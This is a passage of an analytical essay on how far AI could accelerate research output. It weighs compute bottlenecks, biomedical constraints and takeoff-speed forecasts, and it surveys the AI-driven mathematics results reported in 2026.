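If AI researchers need few chips to think, running them would leave most of the computing power for experiments. A DeepMind researcher guessed that halving the computing power for experiments would slow progress by about 38%, but cutting it by 1% would slow progress by only 0.7%. At Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, the thinking of 10,000 researchers would take less than 1% of Anthropic's research chips. Even ordinary ideas could make up for the lost computing power if they prevented a few failed experiments. However, today's AI agents may need far more computing power than this to do equally useful work.

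OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of the company's research computing power used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. The share must have been below 1% at the start, and OpenAI doesn't give its current size. The company evidently thought the models' work was worth the experiments it gave up, though it adds that such figures don't measure research progress.

#### Two estimates from four companies

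Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between thinking work and computing power in AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations from four companies: DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. For each year they estimated the number of employees, the average wage, the price of renting chips and the computing power used for research. They then looked at how computing power per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to labor.

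The paper's basic specification gives an elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor of 2.58. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that labor's share of their research costs fell. In the formula, this happens only if the two inputs are good substitutes, in which case abundant research labor could make up for a shortage of chips.

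The other specification counts experiments instead of computing power. As a company's best models grow, it may need larger experiments to find out what will improve them. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided the computing power for research by the amount used for training, which gives the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its leading models. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

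The data can't show which specification is right. Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of what they used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the second equation, which may explain much of its close fit. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and some wages come from job advertisements.

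The one-third figure is doubtful. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two sources seem to distinguish training from research differently.

Whitfill and Wu point out that if the basic specification were correct, adding training compute should not change the estimate, but doing so changes it from 2.58 to −0.10. That is a good reason to distrust the 2.58, though the −0.10 may also be unreliable, since both specifications could be wrong. The two economists later joined Cunningham's team, which calls the 2025 findings inconclusive in its paper.

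#### Smaller, cheaper and better experiments

Forethought, a research group, gives several reasons to think that computing power limits AI research less than manufacturing data suggest:

- Most studies of factories observe the ratio of labor to capital changing by about a factor of two, whereas an AI workforce could change it by factors of thousands.
- Estimates over longer periods find higher elasticities, perhaps because firms need time to reorganize around an abundant input. Fast AI workers might do this in weeks.
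- The factory studies count additional workers, not better ones. Eight AI researchers in a survey gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a company's best.
- If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments with models of the same ability on the same chips.

One objection to the last point is that companies keep building larger models and need experiments of a similar size. Forethought replies that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell considerably. If such experiments were indispensable, progress should have slowed, but algorithms kept improving.

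This is a strong reply to the claim that only near-frontier experiments count, but a researcher who could run only small experiments might still miss some of the most valuable improvements. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and others that training algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

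Forethought thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, based mainly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited thinking, such as stopping bad experiments early and improving every part of the software. In that range, a hundred times as much thinking would make progress 6 to 10 times as fast if thinking and computing had equal weight. But the DeepMind researcher's guess implies a weight of about 0.7 on computing, which would make progress only about 2.7 to 4 times as fast. That could still narrowly count as a jump in AI software.

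AI can also increase the supply of computing by getting more out of existing chips. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously made several such improvements to the software that runs the company's models. This work suits AI well because the results are quick and measurable. But the gains are limited. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

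Better evidence would be fairly easy to get. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power and compare their progress, using AI workers as a cheaper form of labor. They also suggest a less expensive option, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would expect with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or twice both. Ho and Whitfill also call for experiments in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, because they think the debate rests on shaky data and assumptions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer theoretical model of AI research, leaves the computing power needed for experiments to future work.

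### Biology and medicine

In a 2024 essay, Amodei forecast that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He also listed five limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, constraints that people impose, and the laws of physics. He expected intelligence to find ways around most of these over time, but not the laws of physics.

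The forecast implies that progress will be ten times as fast. By Amdahl's law, this is possible only if the work that AI can't speed up takes up at most a tenth of the present timeline, or if researchers find ways to do much less of it. Agrawal and colleagues note that executives like Amodei know the technology well but also benefit from optimism when they raise money. They contrast the forecast with the view of the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI is unlikely to change the process of science on a large scale within ten years.

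Blekhman writes that much of biomedical research is waiting. A successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and in some disease studies the mice then have to grow old. Ethics committees must approve work on animals and people, universities negotiate over data and materials, and recruiting people for a clinical study can take years. AI could write the applications faster, but this would save little time if the committee still met only once a month.

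Human trials are the hardest part of drug development to shorten. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. Phase 3 is usually the last and largest round of testing before approval, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has said a new drug takes ten years on average. If AI made everything before Phase 3 instant, a drug that now takes ten years would still take three to four, which is about 2.5 to 3.3 times as fast.

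AI could also raise output without speeding up research, by improving the choice of what to test. Much of the effort in medicine goes into testing things that fail. Suppose one drug in ten that enters human trials reaches patients. If AI raised that to three in ten, the same hospitals and volunteers would yield three times as many new drugs. Agrawal and colleagues include a similar effect in their model, where the productivity of science is the product of four terms, for generating questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them, so doubling the quality of the designs doubles output even if testing gets no faster. But this gain is limited too, because a success rate of one in ten can rise at most tenfold.

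To choose better candidates, AI has to predict which ones will work, and that requires data. AlphaFold learned from many thousands of protein structures that experimenters had already determined. No comparable data exist on how new molecules affect the whole human body over several years. Simulation can replace an experiment when researchers know the underlying rules or have enough past results, but it is least reliable for the unfamiliar cases where a discovery would be most valuable. AI could help design experiments to fill in the missing data, but someone still has to carry them out.

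Running trials in parallel would also raise output, since ten trials can take the same time as one if there are enough patients, doctors and money. More drugs would be approved each year, but each would take just as long to test. If AI produced ten times as many good drug candidates in 2027, and all of them went straight into trials that lasted as long as rentosertib's, approvals would not rise until 2030 or 2031. Medical knowledge might jump earlier, because researchers learn from each stage of testing.

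Amodei argues that clinical trials go faster when a treatment works very well, and cites the COVID-19 vaccines, the first of which regulators authorized within a year of the virus's discovery. A large effect can be detected with fewer patients, and companies can overlap stages of testing if they accept the financial risk. But the vaccine trials also finished quickly because so many people were catching the disease. A drug meant to slow aging or prevent dementia would need a much longer trial, unless researchers first found an early sign that reliably predicted the later benefit.

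Laboratory work before human trials has more room to speed up. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco company that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. The company also built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its procedures in advance, keeps veterinarians on standby and is hiring engineers to add robots. Blekhman concludes that the speed comes from reorganizing the laboratory, not from AI. That seems right, but it also weakens the case that these delays are fixed, since a company with a strong enough reason removed them.

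Abundant AI researchers would give many more laboratories a reason to speed up their experiments, because fast testing is much more valuable when good ideas are plentiful. Money should then move towards robots, animal facilities and faster approvals, as it moves to the slow tasks in Jones's model. How soon this raises research output depends on how fast people can build and staff the new laboratories. Robots can work through the night and repeat thousands of small experiments, but they can't make a mouse age faster, and a 24-hour result in a mouse doesn't show that a drug is safe for a person to take for ten years.

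## Whether the rise would be sudden or gradual

Total research effort could shoot up once AI did more of it than humans, even if the number of AI chips and the efficiency of AI models only kept growing as they have in recent years. A sudden rise therefore doesn't require a sudden event, though the invention of a much better kind of AI could also cause one.

### Fast growth and breaks in trend

A break in trend is an advance that puts some measure far ahead of where its past growth would have taken it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) expresses the size of a break in years. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and was growing by two units a year. If an invention brings it to 800 today, it has made 100 years of progress in five and reached that level 95 years early. AI Impacts counts a break of 10 to 100 years as moderate and a longer one as large.

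AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends and found that 12 contained a large break that clearly stood out from the earlier data. Nuclear weapons, for instance, increased the energy released per weight of explosive by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate would have. But AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain breaks, so breaks are probably rarer in technology generally. The best chess programs showed no break equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate between 1984 and 2018.

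Growth can be fast without a sudden jump. If AI effort multiplies by 25 every year, a 25-fold increase the next year is on trend. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such growth to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps at the scale of a millimeter but is still too steep to ski.

Research output can also jump without a break in the level of technology. If technology usually improves by 1.25% a year and research output rises to five times its trend, technology makes five years' worth of progress in one year. It is then four years ahead of its trend, which is too little to count even as a moderate break.

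A sudden improvement in a technology may not change its effects suddenly. Penicillin cures syphilis, yet AI Impacts found that it caused no sudden drop in US syphilis deaths equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Similarly, AI's ability could jump while research effort rises slowly because the new system costs too much to run widely. Even if effort did jump, output could still rise slowly because experiments take as long as before.

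Forecasters often use "slow" for changes that most people would find very fast. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* describes Paul Christiano's test, under which the rise is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% recently. Research output could easily jump during a rise that is slow by this test.

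### How long AI would take to overtake human research

AI research effort would have to grow a hundredfold to go from a tenth of the human level to ten times the human level. The number of years this takes is ln 100 divided by the ln of the yearly growth factor.

| Yearly growth in AI effort | What the rate assumes | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| 25-fold | Computing power for running AI grows 2.5-fold, and the computing power needed for a given ability falls tenfold | 1.4 years |
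| 4.6-fold | Chips' capacity to run agents keeps growing as it did in the year to mid-2026, and models become no more efficient | 3.0 years |
| 2.6-fold | Capacity grows only as fast as the chips' peak arithmetic, and models become no more efficient | 4.8 years |

Most of the visible change comes in the second half of the crossing. People and AI together supply 1.1 times the human effort at the start, 2 times at the halfway point, when AI matches people, and 11 times at the end. Total effort therefore less than doubles in the first half and rises 5.5-fold in the second, which lasts about 0.7, 1.5 or 2.4 years at the three rates. With λ at 0.75, a 5.5-fold rise in effort raises output about 3.6-fold, not counting the effect of ideas getting harder to find. A jump is therefore possible at the two higher rates if nothing else holds research back, and the lowest rate is a borderline case.

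All three rates depend on research keeping a constant share of AI computing power. If developers raised that share from 1% to 10%, AI research effort would grow tenfold in the time it took to reassign the chips. That increase is half of the crossing and would otherwise take a year and a half at 4.6-fold annual growth.

The crossing also takes this long only if AI effort starts at a tenth of the human level. Suppose AI became able to do a researcher's whole job using the chips made through 2027, with a tenth of their capacity going to research. Earlier estimates for this case range from 140,000 to 70 million researcher-equivalents, depending mainly on how many agents it takes to do one researcher's work. That is between 2% and nearly 800% of human effort. At 4.6-fold yearly growth, AI would then reach ten times human effort after between two months and more than four years.

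### Hardware that is already waiting

The two-month case is an example of a hardware overhang, because the chips would already exist when the software arrived. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* contrasts this with the case in which the software comes first. The earliest powerful systems are then expensive and stay rare until hardware gets cheaper. *Taboo compute overhang* warns that many people misunderstand the similar phrase "compute overhang" and advises writers to avoid it or define it each time.

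One version of the argument is based only on the chips used to train the new system. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* uses the example of Llama 3 70B, a language model that Meta trained on about 24,000 H100 chips. One of these chips can generate about 2,000 tokens a second with the model. If each copy runs at 40 tokens a second, one chip can run 50 copies, and the whole cluster can run about 1.2 million. If the figures were similar for an AI that matched human researchers, more than a million copies could start work when training ended.

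The figure of 50 copies per chip is probably too high for research. Llama 3 70B is a small model by current standards, and agents on long tasks fill a chip's memory with their histories. Li and Bye's estimates imply only one to five agents per chip for the best models, even on much newer hardware. At that rate, 24,000 chips would run 24,000 to 120,000 agents. But leading developers now have far more chips, so the overhang could still be large.

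AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that easy copying can't cause a sudden jump by itself. Anyone who writes a better audio player can put it on millions of computers, but those computers already have a slightly worse one. Copying makes a jump larger only if the new software is much better than what it replaces. By this reasoning, a million human-level AI researchers would cause a jump only if the chips running them had been doing something much less useful just before.

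### The last human step

A slightly better AI could be much more useful if it took over the only remaining step that needs a person, because the work people still do limits the speed of the whole process (Amdahl's law).

If AI took over another ten percentage points of research work every year, the limit on research speed would rise from 2 to 3.3 times the original speed in the two years from 50% to 70% automation, and from 3.3 to 10 times in the two years from 70% to 90%. Automating the last tenth would remove the limit that human thinking imposes, leaving only experiments and other slow steps. Steady progress in AI ability could therefore produce a sudden rise in output at the end.

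Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI research is approaching this point. In *Automating AI Research*, he wrote in May 2026 that AI could already automate much, and perhaps all, of the engineering in AI development. He was less sure how much AI could contribute to the rest of research, such as coming up with new directions. He estimated a chance of 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement.

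Two tests that Clark cites show the difference between the kinds of work. In one, models have to make a small training program run faster. Anthropic's models made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026, while a person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In the other, agents have to improve small language models by further training. In the spring of 2026, the best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions made by human teams.

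The arithmetic behind a sudden late rise in research output is correct, but the rise would be sudden only if AI became able to do the last few human tasks in quick succession. If choosing good research directions or handling unfamiliar equipment remained beyond AI for another decade, research would stay near the limit set by those tasks for that decade, though it could still be several times faster than before.

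### A new method that works like the brain

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, expects a sudden rise, caused by a method nobody has invented yet. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never be able to found and run a billion-dollar company unaided, but that a learning algorithm like the brain's could. His evidence is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units. The design is simple enough to fit in the human genome, yet it enabled humans to invent farming, science and computers.

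Byrnes guesses that once such an algorithm does anything impressive, it will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He expects this to take two years at most, and wouldn't rule out a single training run passing both points within a week. He compares this to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting it to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took little more.

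The brain's computing power is central to this view. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes at synapses, narrows it to 10^13 to 10^14 per second, and allows one FLOP for each. He concludes that 10^14 FLOP/s is more than enough for human-level AI. He also thinks the brain holds less than 100 billion bits of learned information, about a thousandth of the number of its synapses, so memory would be less of an obstacle than it is for brain emulation. On these estimates, a single gaming computer could run a human-level AI, and he now guesses that one could also train it.

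If 10^14 FLOP/s is enough to run an AI that can do a human researcher's work, the world's chips in mid-2026 could run about 300 million of these AIs. Together they would work about 170 times as many hours as all human researchers. AI research effort could then go from almost nothing to far above ten times the human level as fast as chip owners installed the software, without any more chips and even if the AI never improved itself.

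The brain proves that some algorithm of this kind exists, but not how much work separates a first impressive version from a finished one. Byrnes offers the 0 to 30 person-years as a guess. AI Impacts points out that people have invented many simple things before, and few of them caused large jumps in progress. Byrnes replies that a slow rise would require some ingredient that takes a long time to get right, and he can't see what it would be. That is a fair challenge, but failing to foresee an obstacle in an unknown method is weak evidence that there won't be one.

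Byrnes also expects language models to remain research tools, like search engines and programming libraries, until the new method arrives, probably in 5 to 25 years. That they will remain only tools is harder to believe now that agents have doubled their success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks in seven months. If language models came to do most research first, a brain-like method could still be a great advance, but research output would already be much larger, so the jump would be smaller in proportion.

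### Weaker systems first

Christiano argues that an AI able to transform research will have slightly worse predecessors that people are already using, because developers try to make AI useful and can earn money from a system long before it can do everything. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes his version for the whole economy, in which AI that could bring 100% growth comes some years after AI that could bring 50%. Applied to research, this means AI effort would pass through a tenth of the human level as it rose. Christiano still gives a fast rise about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

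The best-known counterexample is human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans are closely related, and a human brain has only about three times as many synapses, but chimpanzees have far less than a third of human technology. A small improvement in AI might likewise bring a huge gain in research ability. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for technology, whereas AI developers select for useful work at every step. Developers would therefore find uses for an AI comparable to a chimpanzee, and optimize it for those uses, long before they built one comparable to a human.

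Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who has debated this with Christiano, replies that a system can have very different effects from a predecessor with nearly the same design. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was an almost identical pile of material that couldn't. Whether AI research has a threshold like this depends on how useful partial ability is. So far it seems quite useful, since companies spend heavily on agents that fail at many of their tasks. This favors Christiano's account of how the rise begins, although the last part of the rise could still be sudden if AI took over the remaining human steps at about the same time.

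Davidson's model estimates how long the stage of partial ability would last. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), he measures AI's ability by the share of the economy's thinking tasks that it could readily do, weighting each task by what people earn for it. This share grows with effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. His best guess is that going from 20% of tasks to 100% takes 10,000 times as much effective compute. According to Open Philanthropy's abstract of the full report, the model's median prediction is that the rise from 20% to 100% would take three years.

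For a 10,000-fold increase in three years, training computation and efficiency together would have to grow about 22-fold a year. They have recently grown about 13.5-fold a year, and at that rate the increase would take three and a half years. The rest of the growth comes from higher spending and from AI speeding up AI research. Davidson expects AI to be speeding up this research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the economy.

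Davidson's personal view is that there is a 25% chance the stage lasts less than a year and a 20% chance it lasts more than ten. The stage could be long because AI could automate many tasks in ways that don't lead to automating the rest. Machines and other inventions may have taken over more than 80% of the thinking tasks people did in 1700, when most worked on farms, without coming close to general intelligence.

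The stage can be short without a break in trend, either because AI is already improving quickly or because a little more training adds a lot of ability. It can also be short because partial automation is hard for firms to use. Firms organize jobs around one person who knows the whole context, and reorganizing them usually takes decades. AI that can do whole jobs may arrive before most firms have made use of AI that can do a fifth of the tasks, in which case much of the effect would come at once.

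Davidson expects AI's abilities to grow faster than its use. He guesses that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them, but that its use will take about ten years to spread from 20% to more than 95%, because habits, regulation and resistance from workers will slow it. He expects AI research to be an exception, since developers can use their own systems without waiting for anyone else. So research output could rise suddenly in AI and gradually in most other fields.

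### AI that is expensive at first

A hardware overhang shrinks if the first AI able to do a researcher's job needs a lot of computing power. Davidson mostly sets this possibility aside in his full report. When he wrote it, renting a chip that delivered 10^14 FLOP/s cost about $1 an hour. If matching the brain's computation takes 10^15 FLOP/s, it would have cost about $10 an hour, less than most researchers earn. But if it takes 10^17 FLOP/s, it would have cost about $1,000 an hour. In a footnote, Davidson acknowledges that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive and then become cheaper.

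AI systems based on language models will probably be expensive to run when they first match human researchers. A developer can often get an existing model to do a harder task by running it for longer, or by running many copies and keeping the best result. Someone will pay for this as soon as the result is worth the cost, well before a cheap model can do the same work. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* lists this as a counterpoint to its own argument, since groups of weaker systems might reach human level sooner at a higher cost per worker.

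The delay might be short, however, because the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year. At that pace, an AI researcher that cost $1,000 an hour would cost $50 within one to two years. A high initial price would therefore make the rise in research output rapid rather than instant, unless efficiency gains slowed down.

### AI that improves AI software

AI could speed up the rise in research output by improving its own software. If AI researchers find a way to run an equally capable model on half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who can then look for the next improvement. For this loop to speed up, doubling the research effort on algorithms has to at least double their quality while the number of chips stays the same, according to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, by the careers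 organization 80,000 Hours.

The knowledge-growth equation gives the same condition. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. With a fixed number of chips, research effort is proportional to A, so the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last; if it is smaller, each takes longer and progress slows. For example, with λ at 0.75, each doubling takes 16% less time than the one before if β is 0.5, and 19% more if β is 1. With β at 0.5, if the first doubling took six months, the equation would fit infinitely many doublings into about three years. Software must reach some limit before then, so the equation can describe only the beginning of such a burst.

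Nobody knows whether the loop would speed up or fade for AI software. 80,000 Hours reports that estimates from past research on algorithms are consistent with either, with a good chance that it speeds up. A shortage of computing power for experiments would make fading more likely, because extra AI researchers would then add less. For technology as a whole, the values λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 fall well within the range where the loop fades.

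Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the loop would most likely fit three years of AI progress, and possibly as many as ten, into one. Better algorithms have recently let the same chips run a little more than three times as many copies each year. Combined with 2.6-fold annual growth in the number of chips, this gives a crossing time of about 2.2 years. If three years of software progress happened in one, the crossing would take 1.1 years. If ten did, it would take less than five months.

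The loop can also begin before AI does the whole job. In Davidson's simulations, AI's help with its own development shortens the time it takes to go from handling 20% of tasks to 100% by a factor of about 2.5. Other loops are slower because they involve building physical things. AI companies can spend their revenue on more chips, use them to run more AI workers, and so earn more revenue. 80,000 Hours contrasts people who expect software to drive a burst lasting 3 to 12 months with those, often economists, who expect chips and robots to drive a build-up over 5 to 20 years.

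### What depends on the brain-compute estimate

| Position | Role of the brain-compute estimate |
|---|---|
| Overhang in the world's chips | Sets how many AI researchers they could run, until someone can measure a real system |
| Overhang in the training hardware | None, because the calculation uses the model's own running cost |
| Byrnes's brain-like method | Central |
| Christiano's weaker systems first | None |
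| Davidson's model | Supports the assumption that AI will be cheap to run, and influences his guess about training |
| Software loop | None in the condition for speeding up |

Davidson's largest uncertain input is his guess about how much computation training would take. He built on Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast, which used the brain as one guide to that amount. His median is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If he lowers it to 10^31 FLOP, his probability that AI goes from doing 20% of tasks to all of them within a year rises from 25% to 40%.

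Where the number of AI workers depends on the brain-compute estimate, too low an estimate means a delay until growth makes up the difference. If an AI researcher needs 100 times as much computing power as expected, the delay is 1.4 to almost 5 years at the three growth rates. This is as long as the crossing takes, because both involve a factor of 100. An error this large could delay a jump without making it less steep.

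Brain estimates can also support the case against a sudden rise. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues that the brain is already close to the physical limits of efficient computing, which leaves AI little room to improve itself rapidly. Even if that is right, it mainly limits how far AI could surpass the brain. Millions of AI researchers no more efficient than people would still greatly increase research effort.

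### A plateau at human level

AI might reach the level of human researchers and then stop improving for some years. Present methods might not work beyond that point, governments might halt development once AI could clearly replace experts, or developers might hold back for safety reasons. The number of AI researchers would then equal the available computing power divided by what each one needs, so it would grow only as fast as the stock of chips. If a war cut off the supply of new chips, the number would hardly grow at all.

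The table shows what would happen if a tenth of the world's chips in mid-2026 ran AI researchers at realistic utilization, with no further growth. It uses a λ of 0.75 and leaves out bottlenecks.

| FLOP/s for one AI researcher | AI effort as a multiple of human effort | Research output as a multiple of its earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 170 | 47 |
| 5 × 10^13 | 34 | 14 |
| 10^15 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
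| 10^17 | 0.017 | 1.01 |

Here an error in the estimate of computing power per researcher doesn't shrink with time. At 10^13 FLOP/s, research output would jump enormously even though AI had stopped improving, while at 10^17 hardly anyone outside the AI companies would notice a difference. The second row uses the figure implied by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's work on ordinary tasks. That figure would be the best guide if AI could do all of a researcher's work with no more computing power, but the hardest tasks may well need much more.

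Any jump in this case would also fade over the following decades as ideas became harder to find, unless the number of chips grew or AI started improving again.

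## What AI has done to research output so far

Mathematics is the only field in which AI has clearly raised research output to several times its earlier trend. The rise came in the second half of 2026, before any AI system could do all of a mathematician's job. In AI research and biology, AI has added a lot of research effort and made some tasks much faster, but nobody has measured a comparable rise in discoveries.

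### Famous problems in mathematics

Mathematicians keep lists of open problems, which makes progress easier to count than in most sciences. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked problems by how often papers mention them and checked when each of the top 100 was solved. In the six months to early December 2026, 32 were solved, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together. The most solved in any single year before then was four, so the recent annual rate is 16 times the previous record and more than 60 times the earlier average. Even if three-quarters of the 32 turned out not to count, the rate would still be four times the record.

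The count probably overstates the rise in mathematics as a whole, because AI companies deliberately choose famous problems. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes the solutions as an unusual form of marketing. It reports that OpenAI turned its best model on the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list with a million dollars offered for each, only after hearing that its rival Anthropic had already solved at least one. A problem can also be mentioned often without being important, and no list of such problems covers the new theories and minor results that make up much of the field. The measure will soon stop working, because at the recent pace the other 68 problems would run out in about a year.

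Counts that include less famous problems have a different weakness, because some of the solutions are old or don't answer the original problem. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of Paul Erdős's problems changed from "open" to "solved" on the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website between January 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of these years earlier without anyone updating the list. In late November 2026 a new website, Left to Solve, reported 2,616 solutions by AI agents within days of its launch. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*, many of the problems came from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, and some agents had correctly proved the wrong statement because someone had mistranslated the original problem for the proof checker.

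A better test would fix the list of problems and the budget in advance. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes such a test from September 2026, with 68 significant Erdős problems that Bloom selected from those still open in August.

djbinder found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. One might have expected a larger share for AI, since a computer can try a great many cases and a single case can disprove a general claim.

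### From nine problems to hundreds

In May 2026 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, according to The Indian Express's *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with each advance on a problem whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. In September its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, by finding a case in which they do.

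On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, close to djbinder's figure. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by October 10 and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

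Many of the results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Leech and colleagues put the share at 42%, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts 127 problems, or 34%.

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. The model made progress on 9% of them and fully solved about 6%. People outside the company don't know which problems it failed on, so they can't yet tell what kinds of problem remain hard for AI.

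On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns how the prime numbers are spaced. In a letter included in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he combined two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right way of extending them. He says Claude then did much of the rest and "far outpaced" him near the end. Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale* that the two organizations that maintain Lean and its main library of proofs checked the 17 million lines of code and declared full confidence in the result. A week before the proof, forecasters had expected one around 2035.

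### The computing behind the results

The October results were cheap, and the ten August results were cheaper. Each October result took about three hours of the computing that OpenAI sells as ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues convert very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, all 4,000 cost $0.4 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress. The tokens used to find all ten August solutions would have cost about $2,000, according to OpenAI's statement in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

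Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, and Hindustan Times reports that they needed 88 hours. In total, OpenAI spent millions of dollars' worth of computing on the Millennium Prize Problems.

Companies have also used large teams of agents to check old proofs. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, and the human proof that the list is complete runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, translated the proof into computer-checked form in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes a similar project for Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents finished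 in 11 days under one researcher. A human team led by Georges Gonthier took six years, until 2012, to do the same for the odd-order theorem, which is only one step in the classification.

These two projects increased speed more than output, because mathematicians already accepted both theorems. But a checked proof is more reliable, and later work can build on it automatically.

The table converts each effort into years of full-time human work. It counts either an hour of an agent's running time as an hour of work, or 240,000 tokens as a working day's thinking.

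| Work | Computing | Human years |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem | 10,000 agents for 88 hours | up to 490 |
| One October result, with its share of failed attempts | 11 to 215 million tokens | 0.2 to 4 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | dozens of agents for 24 days | 16, if there were 50 agents |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | dozens of agents for 11 days | 7, if there were 50 agents |

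The second row is hard to explain by the amount of thinking alone. Experts had worked on many of those problems for decades, and must often have spent much more than four years in total on a single problem. The model's advantage was probably that it could draw on more mathematics than any one person and combine known methods in ways nobody had tried. So the size of the AI workforce, which a brain-compute estimate helps to predict, did not limit mathematics in 2026. The quality of the best model mattered more, and once that model was good enough, a tiny share of the world's chips could produce hundreds of results.

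### Proofs and understanding

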